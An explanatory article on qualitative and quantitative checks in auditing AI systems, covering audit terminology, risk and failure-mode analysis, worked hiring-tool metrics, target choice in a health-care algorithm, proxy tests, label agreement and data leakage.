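# Qualitative and quantitative checks in the algorithmic assessment of AI systems

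## What an algorithmic assessment checks, and when

An algorithmic assessment is a technical examination of an AI system's design, data, behaviour and records against stated criteria. The system might rank job applicants, estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or write answers to questions. The criteria might come from a law, an industry standard or the developer. The aim is to find out whether the system does its job well enough and whether it treats some people worse than others. The assessment can start before anyone writes code.

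Assessors make two kinds of check. In a qualitative check, people make a judgement by reading documents or code, interviewing staff or users, or examining outputs. In a quantitative check, someone computes a measurement from data or test runs, often to compare it with a pass mark. A qualitative check can also produce a number. For example, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, grade systems on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One row covers whether the team has thought about how staff do the task today and how the AI system will fit in. An assessor who awards a 3 on that row has made a judgement after talking to people.

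### Audits, impact assessments and governance reviews

People in the field use these terms loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, so in a law the term may refer to a developer's self-assessment or to a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, uses "assessment" as an umbrella term that covers evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a system or the organisation behind it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, such as a stated amount of training computation, is true. An audit is an assessment that reports against set criteria, usually carried out by someone independent of the team that built the system.

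Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, reserve "assessment" for work that an organisation's own staff or hired advisers do for its benefit, and "audit" for independent work on behalf of the public or another outside party. The distinction matters in practice because an adviser can help repair the system and adapt the questions to the client, whereas an auditor who did the same would end up judging their own repairs. Kim and colleagues prefer a third word, "assurance", for examinations that run throughout a system's life and cover how people built it as well as what it produces. A buyer who hears that a system passed an audit therefore learns rather little without knowing who examined it and against what criteria.

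An impact assessment starts from the people a system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard that gives guidance on these assessments, covers effects on individuals, groups and society from the system and its foreseeable uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes a risk assessment, which a system's creators or commissioners do before it goes into use, from an impact evaluation, which researchers or policymakers do afterwards. In the risk assessments Hasan and colleagues describe, they first list every affected party and every harm they can find from research, press reports and interviews, without judging the harms' severity. Then they multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood, and do the same for the nearest alternative that uses no AI. A self-driving car might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but still raise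 a serious concern if the collisions happened mostly in certain neighbourhoods.

The choice of technical tests depends on this exercise, because nobody can test for everything. In hiring, for example, it helps assessors decide whether overlooking a good candidate or recommending a poor one is the worse mistake, and therefore which error rate to examine most closely.

A governance review examines who in the organisation is responsible for the system, how the organisation manages quality, and what happens when something goes wrong. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, calls such reviews process-oriented audits and distinguishes them from technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of the AI system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a technology-oriented audit, a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools that compares success rates by sex and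 by race or ethnicity. The European Union's Digital Services Act focuses on process, requiring yearly independent audits of how the largest online platforms manage risk. *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out that an auditor under the European law can find every safeguard in place without learning whether they reduce any harm.

### What to examine, and for which risks

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, offer a map of the technical work. They use "algorithm auditing" for the whole cycle, from documenting a system to certifying it, so their term takes in most of what assessment means here. They divide the thing under examination into three parts:

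- **Data**: the inputs, the outputs and any simulated environment.
- **Model**: its mathematical form, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its hyperparameters (settings that the developers choose) and its objective function, the quantity that training tries to make as small or as large as possible.
- **Development**: the design, the documentation, the building process, and the infrastructure and open-source software underneath.

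*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, applies this to hiring. For data, the assessor looks for protected characteristics among the inputs, such as sex or race, and for proxies, which are features that carry information about such a characteristic without naming it. The assessor uses the outputs to compute error rates for each group and to see how the results change when someone adds noise or removes a feature. For the model, the assessor looks for overfitting, where a model has learned the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new people. For development, the assessor looks at the reasons for including each feature, and at whether and when the team analysed differences between groups.

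The 2024 paper organises its tests around four risks and places accuracy under robustness. A later overview on the OECD's AI policy website, with the same main title, *Towards algorithm auditing*, gives accuracy a heading of its own, "efficacy", which makes five:

- **Bias**: the system treats individuals or groups unfairly.
- **Efficacy**: it performs worse than its use requires, particularly on cases it has not seen.
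- **Robustness**: it fails when the data change or when someone attacks it.
- **Privacy**: it leaks personal or critical data, or lets outsiders reconstruct them.
- **Explainability**: its users and developers cannot understand it.

The sections below go deepest on performance (the efficacy heading), robustness and fairness, and say less about privacy and explainability.

An algorithmic assessment has four steps: triage, assessment, mitigation and assurance. Holistic AI, a London company among the paper's listed affiliations, sells the process as a service. In triage, the auditors document the system and give it a risk level based on where the client uses it, the type of AI, and the system's inputs and outputs. They then assess it against one or more of the five risks. During mitigation, if a feature turns out to correlate with a protected characteristic, the team can drop it, limit its influence,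 or retrain the model on a more balanced sample. Some repairs, such as better documentation, don't change the model. The assessor then tests again. Assurance is a declaration that the system conforms to a given standard, practice or regulation, and Holistic AI also grants it conditionally while some repairs are outstanding. The declaration covers only the framework that the auditors tested against, so a hiring tool with a clean bias audit could still break data protection law.

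Repairs also interfere with each other, and the second round of testing is partly meant to catch this. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chart of possible settings for one model. They require the model's approval rates for two groups to differ by no more than 0.1 and its accuracy to be at least 0.53. Three settings meet both requirements. The framework does not fix such limits, which depend on the sector, the law and the organisation's appetite for risk. How many of the tests an assessor can run depends on their level of access, which ranges from process documents alone to the complete model.

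The paper is a survey and a proposal, and it doesn't test whether assessors who follow its framework find more faults than those who don't. Kim and colleagues went a little further by applying their own framework to a document-tagging tool in a large firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, interviewing eleven people involved with the two systems, and asking six outside experts for their opinion. They describe the evidence as exploratory.

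### One risk, two different questions

Bias in a recruitment model shows why assessors need both qualitative and quantitative checks. Suppose a company trains a model on past applications and uses it to recommend candidates for interview.

The quantitative questions concern what the model does, such as whether it recommends women as often as men, whether its scores correlate with group membership, and who ranks higher among equally qualified applicants. The qualitative questions concern how the model came to behave that way and whether the company can defend it. Answering them requires finding out where the past applications came from, who decided which applicants counted as successful, why the team chose these features, and what the team did to make the process accessible to disabled applicants.

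Each kind of check can miss what the other finds. Some hiring platforms delete gender and address from CVs, and a reader of the design documents would probably approve. Kazim and colleagues explain that this is insufficient because other details in the CV can carry the same information. Amazon retired a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Measuring a tool's outputs can expose this kind of bias even when the stated design looks sensible.

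*The argument for holistic AI audits* describes the reverse failure. An employer's model produces unequal recommendations, so the employer adjusts the scores until the groups are balanced. A test of outcomes then finds no problem. But adjusting scores on the basis of protected characteristics is illegal under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, and the auditor would learn of the adjustment only by asking how the employer produced the final scores.

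A careful process does not guarantee a good result, so the qualitative checks cannot replace the others. Kim and colleagues grade process and outcome separately because each gives an incomplete signal, and they say that their framework does not establish a causal link between the two.

### Checks at each stage of development

Kim and colleagues follow a system from its "value proposition" (what problem it should solve, and whether AI would improve on present practice) through problem formulation, data work, modelling, testing and deployment to monitoring. They recommend an assessment after each stage where practical, since problems are usually easier to fix early. Timing mattered in their own pilots. The firm had already decommissioned the document-tagging tool when the researchers examined it, so any lessons could only help a successor. The housing tool, by contrast, was still in testing.

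The table groups the work into six development stages. In practice, teams move back and forth between them and often return to the data after a bad test result.

| Stage | Qualitative check | Quantitative check | Decision they inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Interview managers, users and affected people about the problem and the present process | Error rate and cost of the present process | Whether to build the system |
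| Data preparation | Review how the team collected and labelled the data, and why it chose each feature | Each group's share of the data; missing values; links between features and protected characteristics | Which data and features to use |
| Training | Review the choice of model and objective | Compare candidate models on cases kept out of training | Which model to take forward |
| Testing before release | Judge whether the test cases resemble real use; read through individual errors | Error rates overall and by group; results after changes to the inputs | Release, repair or stop |
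| Trial | Observe and interview the staff who use the outputs | Results against the present process; how often staff overrule the system | Whether to widen its use |
| Live use | Review complaints, incidents and changes to the system | Changes over time in inputs, error rates and selection rates | Retrain, restrict or withdraw |

### Reading the basic measures from one test

Most of the numbers in the third column come from the same simple count. A model learns from training data, which for the scoring systems discussed here is usually a set of examples with known answers. Its results on those examples overstate its performance, because it may have memorised their peculiarities. Developers therefore test it on held-out data, which are cases set aside that the model has not seen.

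Koshiyama and colleagues write the idea as a formula. For a model f, an input x and a correct answer y, a loss L(y, f(x)) measures how wrong the model's answer is. What one would like to know is the average loss over all the cases the model will ever meet. What one can compute is the average over n held-out cases:

(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the error rate. It is a good estimate only if the held-out cases resemble the future ones.

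Many systems produce a score first and an answer second. Take an invented hiring tool that gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and an employer who interviews everyone at or above a threshold of 60. The held-out data contain 1,000 past applicants, and experienced recruiters judged 200 of them suitable. That makes the base rate, the share who truly have the property in question, 20%. Each applicant falls into one of four cells:

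| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 60 or above | 150 true positives | 100 false positives | 250 |
| Score below 60 | 50 false negatives | 700 true negatives | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- **Selection rate**, the share of all applicants that the tool recommends: 250 / 1,000 = 25%.
- **True positive rate**, the share of suitable applicants that it recommends: 150 / 200 = 75%.
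- **False positive rate**, the share of unsuitable applicants that it recommends: 100 / 800 = 12.5%.
- **Precision**, the share of its recommendations that are suitable: 150 / 250 = 60%.

The tool is right about 850 people in 1,000, so its accuracy is 85% and its error rate is 15%. That accuracy is only 5 percentage points higher than the 80% a tool would reach by rejecting everybody.

If the employer raises the threshold to 75, the tool recommends 120 people, 96 of them suitable. Precision rises to 80%, the false positive rate drops to 3%, and accuracy rises slightly to 87.2%. But the true positive rate falls to 48%, so more than half of the suitable applicants never get an interview. The model is the same at both thresholds. Choosing between them means deciding which mistakes to tolerate, and the employer has to make that decision because the figures in the table don't determine which threshold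 is right.

Precision also depends on the share of applicants who are suitable. If only 40 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the tool, with its threshold still at 60, still recommends 75% of suitable applicants and 12.5% of unsuitable ones, it recommends 30 suitable people and 120 unsuitable ones. Precision falls from 60% to 20%. An employer who relied on the 60% figure for this pool would expect 90 of the 150 recommended people to be suitable, when only 30 are. To test for fairness, assessors fill in the same four cells separately for each group. The US four-fifths rule compares the groups' selection rates.

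Every figure in the table except the selection rate depends on the recruiters' verdicts. Hasan and colleagues call this the problem of "ground truth". A test needs an independent and unbiased way of knowing the right answer, which is hard to find in hiring. Kazim and colleagues define the true positive rate for recruitment by comparison with another model or with manual screening, so it measures agreement with that model or the human screeners. If the recruiters underrated older applicants, a tool that copied their verdicts would score very well. The table would not show this bias, so an assessor would have to ask how the recruiters reached their verdicts.

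## Reviewing the purpose, the design and the data before training

Before a team trains a model, an assessor has no behaviour to measure, so they work from documents, conversations and the data. The team can still drop the project, collect other data or change what the system will predict.

### An internal audit, step by step

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit an AI system before launch. They borrow from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors expect a paper trail. They illustrate the procedure with two invented projects: a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and a tool that screens for child abuse.

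The audit starts with **scoping**, in which the auditors find out what the product is for, which principles the company has promised to follow, and what happened when others built something similar. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. They list the ways the intended use could change people's lives and judge how severe each harm would be in that setting. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first verdict, whether they might come to regret it.

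In **mapping**, the auditors work out who built each part of the system and how the parts fit together. They interview engineers and managers, because a dataset that seems sensible to one team can cause problems when combined with another team's choices. They also start a list of possible failures. A false alarm from the child-abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The smile detector would exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where it isn't customary to smile for photographs.

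**Collecting artefacts** means checking that every expected document exists. If one is missing, the auditors can make the product team write it late, or the auditors can write it themselves.

**Testing** comes after training because the auditors need a working model. They concentrate on the failures they ranked highest and feed the system inputs designed to provoke them. In the final stage, **reflection**, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo-booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default, and go ahead, while the child-abuse project might stall or end at this stage.

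| Stage | What the product team and engineers supply | What the auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of principles | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interviews; records of earlier versions | Map of the people and the system; interview findings; first failure analysis |
| Collecting artefacts | Datasheets on the data; model cards, which summarise a model's intended use and performance | Checklist of documents |
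| Testing | Access to the system | Results of the tests; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Their part of a joint repair plan | Updated failure analysis; file of all design records; summary report |

Company auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which outsiders usually can't. But they share an interest with the people they examine, and Raji and colleagues accept that an internal audit can only be one part of a wider system of checks. Their procedure also doesn't specify how large a performance gap engineers should accept if the smile detector works less well for one group. Because both projects are invented, the paper does not show whether the procedure finds faults that an ordinary review would miss.

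### Ranking what could go wrong

The list of failures that the auditors begin during mapping is a failure mode and effects analysis, a standard tool in aerospace, chemical engineering and medical devices. It is a table with one row for each way in which the product could fail. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- **Severity**: how bad the effect would be.
- **Occurrence**: how likely the failure is.
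- **Detection**: how likely the failure is to slip past the existing checks, so that a high number means people would probably miss it.

Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

For the invented hiring tool from the previous section, the employer builds the training data by matching old applications to personnel records by surname. The match fails for people who changed their surname after applying, most of them women, so the file lists them as never hired. The error affects few people, but it would not show up in the test results because the held-out data come from the same file. A more ordinary failure is that the tool can't read two-column CVs, so applicants who submit them get an error message and have to type everything in again.

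| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels after a change of surname | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Unreadable two-column CVs | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |

*Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* applies the method to the fairness of online exams. On its scales, the first row has a "serious" effect, a "very slight" probability and a "very slight" chance of detection. The team would start with this row. It could make the failure easier to catch by manually checking a sample of applicants who changed their surname. If the detection rating fell from 8 to 3, the product would drop to 9 × 3 × 3 = 81, and the CV layouts would move to the top of the list.

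The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the method in two English teaching hospitals. On the scale used there, an occurrence rating of 5 meant once every six months and a rating of 9 meant once every three to four days. The second failure happens about fifty times as often, yet the multiplication treats it as 1.8 times as likely. So scores of 216 and 90 don't mean that the surname problem carries 2.4 times the risk, or even that it should necessarily come first.

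Very different risks can also have the same product. A hazardous failure that the checks would very probably catch (10 × 6 × 2) and a trivial one that they would almost certainly miss (2 × 6 × 10) both come to 120. The effect of a small disagreement between raters also varies. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity (the first rating) by one point adds 64 in the first case and only 24 in the second. Shebl and her co-authors, who take this criticism from the engineering literature, add that the thousand possible combinations yield only 120 different products.

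A team can keep the table and drop the multiplication. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the product with a priority that gives severity the most weight. Raji and colleagues' risk chart sorts failures into high, middle and low by combined likelihood and severity. Multiplying is sound when the numbers are real quantities. If a fault affects one application in 1,000, an employer that receives 50,000 applications can expect 50 cases. Hasan and colleagues multiply the size of a harm by its likelihood, so the same condition applies to their ethical risk assessments.

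### Choosing what to predict

A model learns to predict one column of a data file, known as the target or label. The file rarely contains what the organisation wants to know, such as who needs help or who would do a job well, so somebody picks a column to stand in for it. A measurement has construct validity if it captures what it is said to measure. Accuracy figures can't show whether the chosen column does this, because they compare the model's predictions with that same column.

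The best-documented case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra-care programmes, which offered help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

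The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did well at predicting its target, cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An assessor who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs in both groups would have found little wrong.

At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on poorer access to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors as possible reasons for the lower costs. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

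To show how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation. They swapped White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it whenever the White patient was healthier, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure depends on information about how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't available in advance. So the researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on patients kept out of training. The table describes the top 3% under each model.

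| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients and moderately reduced the ability to find high-cost patients. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

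This could have happened without anyone being careless. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the actuaries' main comparison of such algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health and cost then cut the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. A reviewer could have raised the problem before training by asking which people might be ill but have low medical bills. Answering that question takes some knowledge of how people get medical care, and no test of the model would have prompted a reviewer to ask it.

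Sometimes no column in the data is suitable, because the idea behind the system is unsound. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, discuss hiring tools that claim to judge a candidate's trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview. Such a tool could give men and women the same average score and still measure nothing relevant to the job, so it would pass an audit that only compares groups. Sloane and colleagues suggest that an assessor write down the tool's name, the stage of hiring where it operates, its goal, its data, how it works, the assumption that links the data to the goal, and where that assumption comes from. For Humantic, a product that profiles applicants' personalities from their CVs and their LinkedIn and Twitter accounts, the assumption is that personality predicts fit for a job, and it rests on the theory that personality is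 stable over time. The assessor can then look up what research has found about the assumption. Sloane and colleagues filled in their own examples from public information, so an outsider can do at least part of this work without the vendor's help.

### Checking the data

Once the target is settled, the assessor first establishes who collected the training data, when, for what purpose, and with what permission from the people in them. A datasheet is a single document containing these answers. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelling them on the sheets that list electronic components' test results and recommended uses. In Raji and colleagues' summary of the method, a dataset's creators explain how they gathered the data, whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so, and whether the data concern people. Because a datasheet is the creators' own account, the assessor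 should check it against the data files. The assessor should also look for people who appear in both the training and the test data, since this overlap would inflate the test results.

It can be unclear who is responsible for this review. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. One of them, a product manager, could not say whether the job of checking that a test dataset was representative belonged to the research team or to the managers whose products used it.

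**Labels** need a separate review. A simple check is to have two people label the same cases independently. Suppose two recruiters read 200 old applications and each marks 40 as suitable. They agree on 160 of the 200, or 80%, but mostly about applicants whom almost anybody would reject. The second recruiter chose only 20 of the 40 people whom the first chose.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. Two recruiters who each picked 20% of the applications at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

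(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.375, a model trained on one recruiter's verdicts would learn a good deal of that recruiter's personal taste. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove the labels right, since two recruiters can share a prejudice.

**Comparing the sample with the target population** shows whether the people in the data resemble those on whom the organisation will use the system. Raji and colleagues do this for a hypothetical smile detector built on CelebA, a public collection of face photographs. The collection is fairly balanced by sex, at 58% female, but 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. Whether that matters depends on who uses the photo booths, and the photo company would have to supply that information.

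Overall shares are not enough, because the groups of most concern may be very small. Hasan and colleagues want test data that resemble the conditions of use, include people's own descriptions of their race and gender, and contain enough cases in the areas of ethical risk, including combinations such as race and gender. In a test set of 1,000 applicants, a group that makes up 5% has 50 members. If 20% of them are suitable, the group's true positive rate is calculated from ten people, so changing the decision for one of them moves it by 10 percentage points. Collecting more cases helps, but asking people for sensitive details creates privacy risks.

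A sample can also match the current applicants and still be skewed if an earlier step affected who applied. Sloane and colleagues describe an employer that corrects the language bias in its CV reader while a separate recruiting tool, used one step earlier, contacts mostly men. A review of the CV reader alone would not reveal the cause of the skew.

#### The proxy test

Deleting a protected characteristic from the data does not remove its proxies. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a developer working on parole decisions who might remove ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which partly reflects how police have treated different groups. Since most data carry some such bias, the developer has to choose between discarding nearly everything and keeping biased features. Hasan and colleagues warn that school names, hobbies and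 interests in CVs can all act as proxies.

A proxy test measures how much information about the characteristic remains in the other inputs. For sex, for example, the assessor removes it from the inputs, trains a separate model to predict it from the rest, and tests that model on people who were not in the training data. The AUC (area under the curve) is a better measure here than accuracy, because a model that always answers "man" would be 70% accurate if 70% of applicants were men. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

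If the AUC is 0.85, the features carry a lot of information about sex, and a hiring model trained on them could treat women differently even though the sex column was deleted. To find which features carry this information, the assessor can repeat the test with one feature or group of features removed at a time.

The result doesn't show that the hiring model uses this information, because the model may rely mainly on other features. It also doesn't show that using the information would be unfair. For example, a nursing qualification is more common among women in many applicant pools, but a hospital recruiting nurses must take it into account. Finding out how the hiring model treats people requires comparing its own results by group.

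A low score is weak reassurance too. If 2% of the women went to a women's college, no man did, and nothing else in the data differs by sex, the test model ranks those few women above every man and gives everyone else the same score. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, barely better than guessing. Yet a hiring model could mark down every one of those women, much as Amazon's recruiting tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". A proxy test also examines only the inputs, so it would miss a fault in the target, such as the one in the health-care algorithm.

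Deciding what to do about a proxy takes judgement. Kusner and Loftus recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what. In their example of work visa decisions, an applicant's country affects their religion, and country, religion and type of work all affect the officials' decision. An algorithm that used only type of work would pass their test of fairness, because it would give the same answer if the applicant had belonged to another religion. But if religion affected which jobs people could get, the same algorithm would fail. Several diagrams can fit the same data, so the assessor needs experiments or people who know the field to judge which is right.

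### Letting the risks choose the tests

Hasan and colleagues also use the ethical risk assessment described earlier to choose which bias tests to run. They first agree with the client on which algorithms and datasets they will examine, which of the client's own tests they can reuse, and what they will publish. Next they carry out the risk assessment and propose further tests for any new risks. Neither side may change the list of tests once the client has accepted it, and they run the tests only after that.

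Fixing the list gives the assessors some independence, since a client can't drop a test when the results start to look bad. But a risk discovered during testing then falls outside the agreed scope.

For a tool that ranks job applicants, the risk assessment shows which kind of mistake is worse and also helps the assessors choose what to check. They find out who applies for the jobs so that they know which groups to compare. Interviews with applicants may reveal complaints that nobody in the company had thought of. If the assessors are worried about a hidden proxy for race or gender, they compare how the tool ranks applications that differ only in that trait.

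The risk assessment also helps when data are scarce. Hasan and colleagues prefer real CVs because artificial ones can differ from them in subtle ways, but a small vendor may have few real CVs with demographic details. In that case, the assessors identify the most likely failures and create artificial CVs to test for them.

Findings about how a system behaves can also add to the list of people at risk. If assessors found that a driving system loses track of people once they pass behind a parked car, they would add cyclists and children to the list, even if nobody had named them at the start. Confidentiality agreements prevent Hasan and colleagues from describing real cases, so their account explains the reasoning but doesn't show how often it changed a test plan or exposed a fault.

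### Whether structured reviews work

Procedures of this kind are much more common than evidence about how well they work. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no sign of evidence that they were usable or effective.

Their own instrument, from January 2026, is among the exceptions. It consists of a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, the four-step grading scale and a template for the final report. The report gives the whole system a single grade on that scale, and the lowest grade means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

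The two pilots found problems that no test of a model would have found. The document-tagging tool existed largely because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The staff received it badly, and the firm never put it into use. At the housing agency, one employee who would use the tool had no way of learning how it affected people in need of housing. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some of those involved struggled to remember the early decisions, which is a practical reason to review a design while the people who made it are still there.

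These findings come from a first trial by the instrument's own designers, who revised it between the two pilots. They did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so the pilots tested the interviews far more than the grading of results. The six outside experts judged the instrument after a ten-minute presentation, without using it. One found it too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Kim and colleagues say that a real test of effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years.

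They also didn't have two assessors grade the same system separately. Three of the experts thought mistakes could arise, partly because different assessors would judge differently. The kappa calculation used for the two recruiters could also measure agreement between two assessors' grades. Until someone reports such figures for this instrument, a buyer can't tell how much a grade depends on who awarded it.

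Agreement would not be enough, as the hospital study shows. Shebl and colleagues followed two teams, 14 staff in all, who separately analysed how wards prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both teams described the main steps correctly. The researchers then compared the teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports, which neither team had thought of. The teams' ratings of severity and likelihood did not correlate significantly with those of the staff who reported the incidents. Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and staff don't report every incident. Still, a team that lists possible failures of an AI system should read complaints and incident reports about similar systems and not rely on its own experience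 alone.

Checklists have their best record in aviation, and Raji and colleagues credit them with improving both safety and design there. They also warn that people can fill in a checklist without thinking, and advise against yes-or-no questions. Reviewers learn more from an engineer's description of how the team assessed a risk than from a ticked box. This advice comes from experience with aircraft, and Raji and colleagues did not test it on AI teams.

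Even a good review may change nothing. In the interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, practitioners at four of the six companies said their company had a formal ethics review team or programme. But product teams can skip the review where it is voluntary, and reviewers who find a problem often have no authority to get it fixed. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and some fixes take months or years. People from different fields also misunderstand each other. One manager observed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure.

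## Testing performance and robustness

The table lists, in order, the usual tests of a trained model's behavior. The assessor should write down what would count as failure before running any of them, because it is easy to find excuses for a result afterwards.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | All cases with known answers | Training, validation and test sets | The same people in more than one set; inputs that would not exist at the time of prediction |
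| Measure and threshold | Validation set; cost of each kind of mistake | A measure, a threshold and a pass mark, in writing | A choice that someone makes after seeing the test results |
| Held-out test | Test set | Error rates with margins | A result below the pass mark, or a margin too wide to tell |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities and real outcomes | Gap between the two | A gap large enough to change decisions |
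| Subgroups | Test results for each kind of case | Separate error rates with margins | A subgroup below the pass mark, or too small to judge |
| Perturbation | Pairs of inputs that differ in one irrelevant detail | How far the scores move | Movement beyond the agreed limit |
| External validation | Cases from another place or period | The same measures again | A large drop from the developer's figures |

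### Splitting the data

Developers usually divide their cases into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between candidate models and settings, and leave the test set alone until the end. If they used the test set to pick the best of fifty candidates, they would partly be picking the luckiest one, and its score would be too high.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split 422,534 hospital admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. It then removed from the validation and test sets any patient who also appeared in the training set. Splitting by date imitates real use, where a model always predicts cases that come after its training data. Removing repeat patients prevents the model from scoring well by recognising patients it was trained on.

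The tested models were deliberately flawed. They used only diagnosis codes to predict which patients would die in hospital, and they reached an AUC (the ranking measure from the proxy test, on which guessing scores 0.5) of about 0.97, higher than published models that used much more of the patient's record. But hospitals finalise these codes only after the stay is over, so a doctor couldn't use such a model while treating the patient. The codes most strongly linked with death included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

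The name for this fault is leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from the way someone collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship disappears in real use, so the test results are usually too good. They distinguish eight types, in three families:

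- **Poor separation of training and test data**: the developers have no test set, process the two sets together, use both to choose features, or leave duplicates in both.
- **Illegitimate features**: an input gives the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. In hiring, a staff number would do the same, since only people whom the employer hired have one.
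- **The wrong test cases**: the test cases are older than the training cases, come from the same people, or leave out the hard ones. A study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 research fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are minimum counts and don't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four contained leakage, and the complex models' advantage disappeared once the leakage was corrected.

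Newer reviews give rates for single fields. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 studies that used one family of public hospital databases to predict events during a hospital stay, and found that 37 (40%) used the diagnosis codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, found leakage in about 65% of 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The median best accuracy was 97% in analyses with leakage and 86% in those without.

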